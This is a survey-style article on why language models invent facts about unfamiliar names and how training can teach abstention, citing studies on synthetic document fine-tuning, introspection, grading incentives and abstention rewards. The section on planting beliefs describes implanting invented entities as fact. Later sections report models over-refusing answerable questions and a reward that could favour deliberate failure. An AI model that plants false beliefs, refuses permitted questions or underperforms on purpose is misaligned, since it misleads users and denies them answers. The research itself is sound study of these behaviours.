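This explains why the output goes wrong, but not why the model treats a seahorse emoji as real. duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* quotes two suggestions from Vogel. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, and the models may have learned this from what those people wrote. Or the people and the models may both have reasonably inferred that one exists, since Unicode has so many other sea animals.

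Models may accept the seahorse emoji because it is plausible, because of the text written about it, or both, and the available evidence doesn't separate these explanations. One test would be to ask about other missing emoji that are just as plausible but that nobody claims to remember. If models accepted those about as often, plausibility would be enough to explain the seahorse. If they accepted only the seahorse, the text about it would be the more likely explanation.

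Either way, the "yes" did not come from examples of the emoji in training. There are only a few thousand emoji, and the common ones appear constantly in training data, so a lack of memories of an emoji should count strongly against its existence, as with the unknown American president. The models evidently did not make that inference.

Newer models mostly give the right answer. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, where several models vote on a question and argue about it, five models agreed that there was no seahorse emoji. In another Opper debate, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro all voted "no", and only Kimi K2.5 voted "yes". In a third, the older GPT-5 sided with Kimi. These are single debates in which the models could read one another's arguments, so they are only a rough guide to what each model would say alone.

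Kimi's answers happen to work as an indirect query. In one debate it dated the emoji's approval to Unicode 11.0 in 2018, and in another to Unicode 15.0 in September 2022. Kimi said both times that the emoji existed but gave conflicting details, the pattern that Agrawal and colleagues associate with invention.

Correct answers may not be reports on the model's memory of emoji either. When heise online asked Gemini and Meta AI in 2025 whether a seahorse emoji exists, both answered correctly, and both had information about Vogel's post. Gemini's answer added that AI models hallucinate this emoji. A model that was trained on text about the mistake, or that can search for it, can avoid it without being any better at detecting what is missing from its memory, so the seahorse emoji is now too well known to be a good test.

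A model that correctly says the emoji doesn't exist may still treat it as real when given a different request. When Opper asked six models about a message that was supposed to contain the emoji, all six voted to present it, including two that had pointed out that it doesn't exist, and Kimi displayed a squid.

### Beliefs planted in training

Researchers can only guess which text produced the seahorse belief, but they can know the source of a belief if they write the text themselves. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train a model on many documents they have generated, such as news articles and company reports, that present invented claims as fact.

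*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used documents about AI models with unusual behaviours, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. The documents also mentioned invented companies and other entities. To measure belief, the researchers gave a model text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word.

They trained Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. The usual way is to train the finished chat model on the documents. The other, which they call grafting, is to train the base model, record how its weights change, and add the same change to the chat model:

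new chat weights = chat weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before)

The table shows the results for Llama, averaged over four sets of documents. The first column of numbers is the average probability of "real" for the planted entities. The other two show how many percentage points higher the probability was for real entities than for unrelated made-up or fictional ones.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Planted entities | Real minus made-up | Real minus fictional |
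|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Chat model trained on the documents | 94.8% | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Change grafted from the base model | 97.8% | 66.1 | 81.2 |

Both methods made the model treat the planted companies as real. Its answers that they exist are in a sense accurate reports on its memory, since it was trained on documents that described them as real. The answers are wrong only about the world, and the model cannot detect that error from its weights.

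After ordinary training on the chat model, Llama surprisingly became much more likely to call unrelated made-up entities real, even though they were not in the documents. The researchers call this reality drift. The drift also affected fictional names. In Qwen3-14B, the probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent, and for the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3 to 53 per cent. With grafting, these probabilities rose to 25 and 18 per cent.

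In Llama, the drift looks more like a change of threshold than a loss of information. The researchers trained probes on true and false statements before the intervention, then applied them to statements that the various entities exist. The probe's AUROC for real against invented or fictional entities was 0.84 before training and still 0.82 after the ordinary method, even though the gap in the model's answers had collapsed. Qwen did lose information, because its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, or to 0.75 with grafting.

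An adapter (a compact set of weight changes) trained on a base model also works on later versions of that model. The developers of OLMo-3-32B published checkpoints from several stages of training. The researchers trained one adapter before any chat training and added it to each later checkpoint. With this adapter, the gap between real and made-up entities was 69.5 points on the final chat model, compared with 72.1 before chat training. Adapters trained at later stages gave gaps of 42 to 49 points on the final chat model.

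Reality drift seems to come mostly from training a finished chat model. When the researchers trained Qwen on the documents before doing their own small-scale chat training, the model treated the planted entities as real but rated unrelated made-up ones only 5 points higher than a control model did. With the ordinary method, adding a tag to the start of each document also removed much of the drift, but it weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

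### Can a model predict its own memory better than an outsider?

Even when a "yes" comes from memory, it might not depend on information that only the model has. Someone who has never used GPT-4 can predict that it will be able to answer questions about Jane Austen but not about a bronze medallist from a 2009 olympiad. A model could make the same prediction about itself from how famous the person sounds.

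To show self-knowledge, a model has to predict what it remembers better than an outside predictor, such as another model or a simple count of page views. Researchers call this advantage privileged self-access.

The test is harder when the outsider is more similar to the model being tested. Suppose models A and B each know 60 villages out of 100, and both know the same 45. Each then knows 15 that the other doesn't, and neither knows the remaining 25. If B predicts that A knows exactly the villages B knows, it will be right on 70 of them (45 + 25). A would have to be right on more than 70 to show any advantage. Only the 30 villages on which the models differ can separate self-knowledge from general knowledge.

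Earlier results are mixed. Kadavath and colleagues' models predicted their own success somewhat better than each other's. Gottesman and Geva's probe predicted a model's knowledge better than page views did, although a model may not use the information a probe can read. In Li and Shi's study, what each model said it recognised followed what other models recognised, not its own record.

The best-known test with other kinds of behaviour is *Looking Inward* (2024) by Binder and colleagues, which asked models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the reply or whether it would favour the short-term option. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same records to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model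 did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself tended to change too.

Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection, but they found it only on simple tasks. The models failed when the replies were longer, and the skill did not carry over to other tests of self-knowledge. To predict a property of a short reply, a model may only need to work out the reply and then read off the property. This would give it an advantage over an outsider, but it wouldn't show whether the reply was based on memory.

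In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open-weight models on grammar and word prediction, where researchers can measure what a model has learned directly from the probabilities it gives to sentences. They then asked the models about the same sentences, for example which of two was more grammatical. The models answered well, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

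The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues only asked theirs questions. The studies also used different comparison models, and a model may predict its own behavior better than an unrelated model can but have no advantage over a nearly identical one.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Models sometimes judged their temperature correctly, but they could do so by checking whether their text was unusual, as any reader could.

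An existence question is a poor test by this standard. When a model correctly answers that a hamlet exists, an outsider with knowledge of the region can often give the same answer.

### Do models know how much they know?

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, designed a task in which general knowledge is no help. They trained small models on the diaries of fictitious people, each of whom had written one to eight entries. Each entry was a separate document with a numbered title, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", and nothing marked the last one. They then asked a model to recall all of a person's entries in order, and counted an answer as correct only if it included every entry, with no mistakes and no invented entries.

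The number of entries was random, so a model couldn't guess it from the name. The training also included the questions and answers for 90 per cent of the diarists, and the researchers tested the models on people from the remaining 10 per cent.

Small models often produced a random number of entries, stopping too early or inventing extra ones. Larger models usually stopped at the right place if they had enough training examples. With 32,000 diarists, a 125-million-weight model from Meta's OPT family gave fully correct answers for 92 per cent of the people tested, compared with 13 per cent for a small Flan-T5 model. Flan-T5 models were nearly perfect when the researchers put all of a person's entries into one document, so their difficulty was in combining memories of separate documents.

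Prato and colleagues conclude that these models know how much they know. An outside model that had never read the diaries could not match these models, which is good evidence that they draw on their own memory. But a model doesn't need the total in advance. It can stop after Tom's fourth entry if "Tom's Diary Entry 5" is unfamiliar, which amounts to answering a small existence question after each entry.

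The researchers' other tests fit this simpler account. When they gave a model the second entry without the first, it continued with the third and fourth. When they gave it the last entry followed by the first, it continued from the first and eventually skipped some entries. The models seem to continue the sequence from the most recent entry. Prato and colleagues had also trained them intensively on this one task, and they point out that the result may not apply to what models learn in ordinary pretraining.

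### Self-knowledge or classification?

Whether familiarity counts as self-knowledge depends partly on how self-knowledge is defined. Ferrando and colleagues describe their latents for known and unknown entities as a form of self-knowledge because the latents carry information about what the model can recall. This information is about the particular model, since further training can change it, as Gottesman and Geva found with their probe. The signal can also help the model decide whether to answer, and people use their own feeling of knowing in the same way. Psychologists count that feeling as knowledge about one's own memory, even if, as Koriat argued, people only infer it from cues.

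The opposing view is that the model only classifies its input. A spam filter's output also depends on its weights and changes if its developers retrain it, but nobody would say that the filter knows which emails it was trained on. On this view, the model labels a name "unfamiliar" just as it might label it Polish or a footballer's, and it needs no representation of itself to do so.

A "yes" to an existence question could be a report on the model's memory or the output of a classifier that has learned to label things as real. The results for the planted entities fit both views. The model's answers changed because its memory had changed, and a copy of the model that hadn't been trained on the documents would have predicted those answers wrongly. But a classifier that had learned new examples of "real" would behave the same way.

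The two views are easier to distinguish when the right answer about the world differs from the right answer about memory, as it does for Sherlock Holmes. But a model can answer correctly about Holmes from general knowledge that he is famous and fictional. A harder test would be to train only one of two copies of a model on documents about an invented village, then ask both whether their training text mentioned it. The village's name wouldn't help either copy answer, so their answers could differ only if they drew on information about their own training.

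## Why does training teach models to invent facts about unfamiliar names?

Many models have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, yet describe the thing anyway. They do this partly because their training links unfamiliar names to confident answers.

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of example requests and good replies, so that it answers users instead of continuing their text. People or other models write these replies, and some contain facts that the model never stored. One example might pair the question "Where is Benedict?" with the answer "Hubbard County". If the model has stored nothing about Benedict, it can memorise this answer, which is slow and helps with only one question. It can instead learn to name a plausible place whenever a place name is unfamiliar, which brings its replies closer to all such examples. It will then do the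 same for places that don't exist.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model never stored

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question using ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

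The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown facts did little harm, and removing them barely changed the results. After 50 passes the model had learned the whole set, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the lower the accuracy. A simple formula fitted the results well:

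accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known facts learned − 8.3 × unknown facts learned

Accuracy is in per cent, and the facts learned are measured as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown to the model, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points (0.5 × 8.3). In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes.

When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from a peak of 95.6 per cent to 55.8. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in what it knew.

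They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered was then 61.8 per cent, and longer training didn't lower it. The model answered fewer than 60 per cent of the questions, so some of that accuracy came from skipping hard ones. But the result suggests that the answers paired with the unknown questions caused the harm, not the questions themselves.

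A fall in accuracy in these tests means the model stopped giving answers it could once recall. It doesn't show how the model responds to a name it has never seen.

### Unfamiliar names get a default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that when a model can't work out the right reply to individual examples, training pushes it towards the reply, or mix of replies, that does best across all of them. They expected the model to fall back on this "blind guess", as they call it, for any new, unfamiliar question.

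They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

They then used trivia questions to train three more models:

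- The first learned the true answer to every question. It gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar.
- The second learned to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions. It abstained more as new questions became less familiar.
- The third saw just as many "I don't know" replies, but on randomly chosen questions. Its abstentions had nothing to do with familiarity.

The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. A random guess among four options therefore scores −1.75 on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3), so the model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining lost 3 points and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

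Developers often score long replies with a second model, called a reward model. If the unfamiliar claims it learned from mostly had high scores, it will score other unfamiliar claims highly and teach the first model to invent. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on replies from its own base model, whose unfamiliar claims are mostly false. The share of true facts in biographies was 64 per cent with this method, compared with 47 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet series, the ordinary model described a yellow dog and his owner, while the model trained with the new reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is close to correct.

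In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with more realistic training data. They split replies that volunteers had written to a wide range of requests into separate claims, then quizzed Qwen 3 4B to see which claims it already knew. They fine-tuned it on versions of the replies that kept different shares of known claims. Every version had the same requests and the same number of refusals (302). The table shows what the models did when asked for biographies of 500 real people.

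| Factual claims kept in training | Biographies declined | True claims made | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | 214 | 2,679 | 52% |
| Half known, half unknown | 13 | 4,268 | 40% |
| Unknown only | 4 | 3,680 | 39% |

The three models were trained on equally many refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, because only the first model's training data had no confident answers that went beyond what the model knew. Making half the claims unknown did as much harm as making all of them unknown, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear effect. The replies with only unknown claims were shorter, which may have affected the comparison.

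Becker and colleagues also tested a model trained mainly on known claims with questions about invented concepts. It declined 66 per cent of them, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained on the original replies. But it also wrongly refused about 27 per cent of answerable questions, compared with about 12 per cent for the other model. The signal-detection measure d′ was about 1.0 for both models, so the training made the model more cautious without making it better at telling invented concepts from real ones.

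### Overconfidence begins before fine-tuning

Models can become overconfident about unfamiliar people during pretraining, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people, adapting a dataset from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Each person had a unique name and six details, such as a birthplace and an employer. The details were chosen at random, so a model couldn't infer one from another and had to remember the person to get them right.

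The models learned in three stages. They first learned how common each detail was, such as how many people came from Shanghai, but not which people did. Then they stopped improving for a time almost proportional to the number of people, while their attention heads formed the pathway that retrieves facts from a name. The models learned about individuals only after that.

As soon as they did, they began to make confident but wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. The best prediction for a stranger gives each city 0.5 per cent, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of ln 200, or 5.3. A model that puts 60 per cent on one arbitrary city and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 6.2, which is worse than that of a model that knows nothing about any individual.

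The model probably invents a city for an unfamiliar name because it has learned to turn a name into one particular city, and it applies the same process to new names. Nothing in the biographies taught it that some names have no details attached. It was still less confident overall about unfamiliar names than about names from the biographies, so some signal of unfamiliarity remained.

This adds to the statistical theory of why pretrained models produce falsehoods. That theory concerns calibrated models, which would spread their guesses over many cities and usually name the wrong one. An overconfident model would also usually name the wrong city, but its errors are harder to detect by checking its confidence.

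### A guessing habit or damaged memories?

Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people, before learning much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in only partly helped. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network without attention behaved similarly, so fine-tuning probably damaged the facts stored in the MLPs.

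This suggests another explanation for Gekhman and colleagues' results. Their model may have overwritten some of its old facts instead of learning a habit of guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the original effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned new facts, and stayed stable when the training set contained no new facts.

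They then taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the name-like places and by at most 4 with the codes. If the harm came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, the two drops should have been equal. The more of each invented name the researchers replaced with pieces of code, the less accuracy fell.

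They explain this with a model of memory in which similar names share storage. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the answer for Milan by roughly:

change towards "Greece" = learning rate × push towards "Greece" × overlap between the two names

A code overlaps little with "Milan", so learning about the code doesn't change what the model learned about Milan. The damage also shrank from 15 points to 2 when the researchers penalised the model for moving away from its earlier predictions while it learned the new facts.

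The experiment is good evidence that much of the lost accuracy comes from interference, but it doesn't rule out a guessing habit. A model that learned to guess about codes might not guess about names. Kaplan and colleagues also counted only wrong answers to questions that the model had once answered correctly, whereas Kang and colleagues looked at questions it could never answer. Interference and a guessing habit could both be at work. The 2026 studies used models of at most 8 billion weights, so they don't show how large either effect is in the leading models.

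### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training can undo some of this. Becker and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of training. The version after ordinary fine-tuning declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and the final version declined 229. The share of true claims rose from 31 to 52 per cent between the two versions.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess can never score worse than abstaining, so developers who choose models and training methods by these scores will tend to favour guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its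 scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with some invented content.

They propose telling the model a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, a guess earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a guess at 40 per cent confidence has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3, or −1.4, and the model should abstain.

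| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 40% | Average score of a guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple safeguard, answering twice and abstaining if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, it picked the better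 of the two answers instead of abstaining.

### Objections to the grading account

Grading can't explain why models start inventing facts, because Zucchet and colleagues' models became overconfident without any benchmark, and Kang and colleagues' models did so through ordinary fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues make the narrower claim that grading explains why the inventions persist.

Benchmarks also affect a model's weights only indirectly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that changing a benchmark's scoring changes training only where developers also train on that benchmark. Otherwise, it affects only which models look best. Kang and colleagues' experiment with rewards is more direct evidence that scoring affects guessing, because the scores were used in training.

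Right-or-wrong grading gives no direct reward for inventing a made-up person's birthday, because the question has no right answer. It can encourage the habit only through questions about real things, where guesses are sometimes right. A blind guess scores 0.25 on average on a question with four options, and 1/365 on a real person's birthday. The habit then spreads to invented names that the model can't tell apart from obscure real ones.

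Stating the penalty helps only if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right. A model that is 90 per cent sure of answers that are right 40 per cent of the time will keep guessing under most penalties. In the 2026 test, all four models were told the rule, but without the safeguard they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question.

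Some errors also have little to do with willingness to guess. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes fail to retrieve or apply facts they have stored. A penalty might make a model abstain in such cases, but it wouldn't supply the fact.

### Has the scoring changed?

According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 tried to keep their fine-tuning examples within what the model had learned in pretraining. That may be one reason Llama 3.1 8B accepted so few invented names on PhantomBench, although Llama 3.3 70B accepted many more. The net score on AA-Omniscience, which Anthropic reports in its system cards, amounts to a confidence target of 0.5.

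Kalai and colleagues found in 2026 that the great majority of popular benchmarks still used right-or-wrong grading. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, lists four widely used benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, including MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers also matters, because it can change which model scores higher. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher net score than the more cautious Gemini 4 Carbon. If each wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, Fable would score about −0.3 per question and Carbon at least 0.24. Fable might abstain more if the question stated that penalty, but a benchmark that leaves the penalty out of its questions can't measure this.

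## How can a model be trained to say that it does not recognise something?

The same kinds of examples and rewards that teach a model to guess can teach it to abstain. Developers first have to decide which questions it should abstain on. They can label training questions by whether the thing asked about exists, so that the model learns to say that real things exist and invented ones don't. Or they can label them by whether the model recalls the thing, so that it learns to answer when it does and abstain otherwise.

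Suppose a training set includes 100 real villages that the model never read about and 100 invented villages with equally believable names. With existence labels, the correct answer is "yes" for the real villages and "no" for the invented ones. The model has no knowledge that would let it tell them apart, so it can only memorise the 200 answers, pick up accidental differences in spelling, or settle on a guess. If it settles on "no", it will deny that real villages exist. With recall labels, the correct answer for all 200 names is "I don't recognise this village." That answer is also true for any other village the model never read about.

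Recall labels are also closer to what a model can detect, because the internal signals Cheang and colleagues studied track recall better than truth.

The training label still has to suit the question. Suppose a model has read a village's name twice but stored no facts about the village. It should answer "When was it founded?" with "I don't know", but it should answer "Is there a village of that name?" with "I think so, though I can't tell you anything about it." Researchers have mostly used factual questions for this kind of training, which teaches a model to say that it lacks a fact, but not to say that it has never seen a name.

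### Labels from the model's own answers

The simplest way to get a recall label is to ask the model. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked a model each question in a training set once and compared its answer with the correct one. Each training example then gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the two matched or "I am unsure" if they didn't.

The researchers tested models with 3 to 13 billion weights and scored them by average precision, which is 100 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. On the MMLU benchmark, the largest model scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning, and it also gained 10 and 13 points on two sets of unfamiliar subjects. Most of the other gains were much smaller, and on one of those sets the 7-billion-weight model scored lower than it did with ordinary fine-tuning (74.6 compared with 78.1).

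A variant chooses the labels without using correct answers. It puts each question to the model ten times and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This variant generally scored higher, but it treats a wrong answer as knowledge if the model keeps repeating it, as GPT-4 did when it named the same authors each time for an invented textbook.

Meta used a more elaborate procedure for Llama 3, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes:

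1. Take a passage from the pretraining text.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether the answers agree with the passage and whether they are informative.
5. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use in training.

Every question comes from text in the training data. The procedure therefore teaches the model to detect when it can't recall something from that data, which is different from detecting a name that never appeared there.

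Whether a question is labelled known or unknown depends partly on how many answers are sampled. If a model gets a question right 10 per cent of the time, a single attempt will usually result in the label "unknown". With eight attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 57 per cent, and with 256 it is almost certain. *REIN* (2026), a method that uses such samples to reward or penalise abstention, therefore treats the boundary between known and unknown as relative to the current model, the number of samples and the sampling settings. An "unknown" label doesn't show that the weights lack the fact.

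More attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely. A model that guessed 256 dates at random would hit a stranger's birthday about half the time, although real models repeat their guesses more often. The problem is worse for existence questions, because a model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would almost always be right at least once. Developers therefore can't tell whether a model knows a village by sampling its answers to "Does this village exist?" They have to ask about its location or history, where a lucky guess is less likely.

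### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, developers can score an abstention differently from a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training method samples a group of replies to each question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If both score −1, both have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention scores 0 instead, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1. In a group of mostly right answers, the abstention scores below the average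 and becomes less likely.

The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, answered without search. For the second row, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and fine-tuned the model to reply "I don't know" to questions where none of the answers was right.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
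| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Rewards for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

In Llama, fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels cut wrong answers by 37 per cent and right answers by 38 per cent. Withholding answers at random would have worked about as well. TruthRL cut wrong answers by 61 per cent and right ones by only 3, so most of its new abstentions were on questions the model would have got wrong. The difference between the two methods was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where the "I don't know" labels cut wrong answers by 82 per cent and right ones by 57.

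Wei and colleagues also tried other scores for abstaining, this time giving Llama documents to consult. When abstaining earned 0.5 points instead of 0, wrong answers fell from 19.4 to 15.8 per cent, but right answers also fell, from 56.6 to 50.5 per cent. When abstaining lost 0.5 points, wrong answers rose to 26.9 per cent and right ones to 57.7 per cent.

The same three-way reward can teach a model to abstain on every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *KARL* that this soon happened in one run. All the model's replies then earned the same reward, so it could learn nothing more from them. The paper calls this the abstention trap. Early in training, most of the groups of replies that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always earns the higher reward.

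Their remedy bases the reward on whether any reply in the group is right. If one is, wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If none is, abstaining scores 1. They first train the model with half the questions rewarded only for right answers, then apply this rule to all of them, so that the model learns to recall more before it learns to abstain. When they used the simpler reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it produced no abstentions to reward.

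| Natural Questions benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: right | wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 44.5% |
| Three-way reward, as in TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

Gao and colleagues rank KARL highest on a reliability score from earlier research, which penalises frequent abstention. But deducting one point for each wrong answer puts KARL ahead in Llama (26.0 to 23.4) and the plain three-way reward ahead in Qwen (6.8 to 2.1). Deducting three points puts the three-way reward ahead in both. KARL clearly keeps more right answers, but whether it is the better method depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

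*TIAR* (2026) also adapts its training to the difficulty of each question, so developers don't have to set a level of risk by hand.

### Why a penalty can silence a model

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a model can come to abstain on questions it can answer. A perfectly rational model would decide separately for each question whether to answer, but training adjusts weights that many questions share. If answering every training question would lose points on average, these adjustments push the model towards abstaining in general.

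Developers usually add a term that penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, which ought to pull it back. If p is the probability that the model answers, v is its leaning towards answering (the logit of p) and v₀ is its original leaning, the strength of the pull is:

β × p(1 − p) × (v₀ − v)

Here β is a constant the developers choose. The push from the reward contains the same factor, p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets little push in either direction, even on questions where answering would earn more reward.

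The researchers tested this on 500 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could usually answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 1. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the training mixture and the model kept answering the easy ones, so the hard questions had caused it to stop answering.

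A 7-billion-weight model collapsed just as fast in a single run and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points. Wei and colleagues may have avoided the collapse because answering everything would not have lost points on their data.

Comparing replies within a group can also cancel the size of the penalty. Suppose 15 of 16 replies abstain and the other is wrong. The wrong reply has an advantage of −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. With a penalty of 9, a model should learn to answer only when it is at least 90 per cent sure, but once answers become rare, the penalty works like a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent.

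Che and colleagues propose that the model should always answer during training and also report a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when c equals the model's real chance of being right. By itself, it would reward deliberate failure. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 30 per cent confidence scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. With α set to 2, the average for trying to answer correctly and reporting confidence accurately rises to 1.39, while the score for deliberate failure stays at 1.

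After training, whoever deploys the model chooses how much confidence an answer needs. A medical service could set a strict threshold and a quiz game a loose one, without retraining the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 98 per cent of answerable questions passed the threshold. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity with a simple trained formula, so they haven't shown that the model could state the same confidence in words.

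### Probes as rewards

Labels and rewards can come from a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its fine-tuning examples from a model's internal beliefs, to reduce both needless refusals and made-up answers. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, use probes to score replies during reinforcement learning.

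One study trained Gemma 3 12B on questions that call for long, detailed answers. One probe marks each factual claim as the model writes, and another estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the retraction or correction, and training rewards high scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the labels for the probes. Using Gemini to score every reply for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

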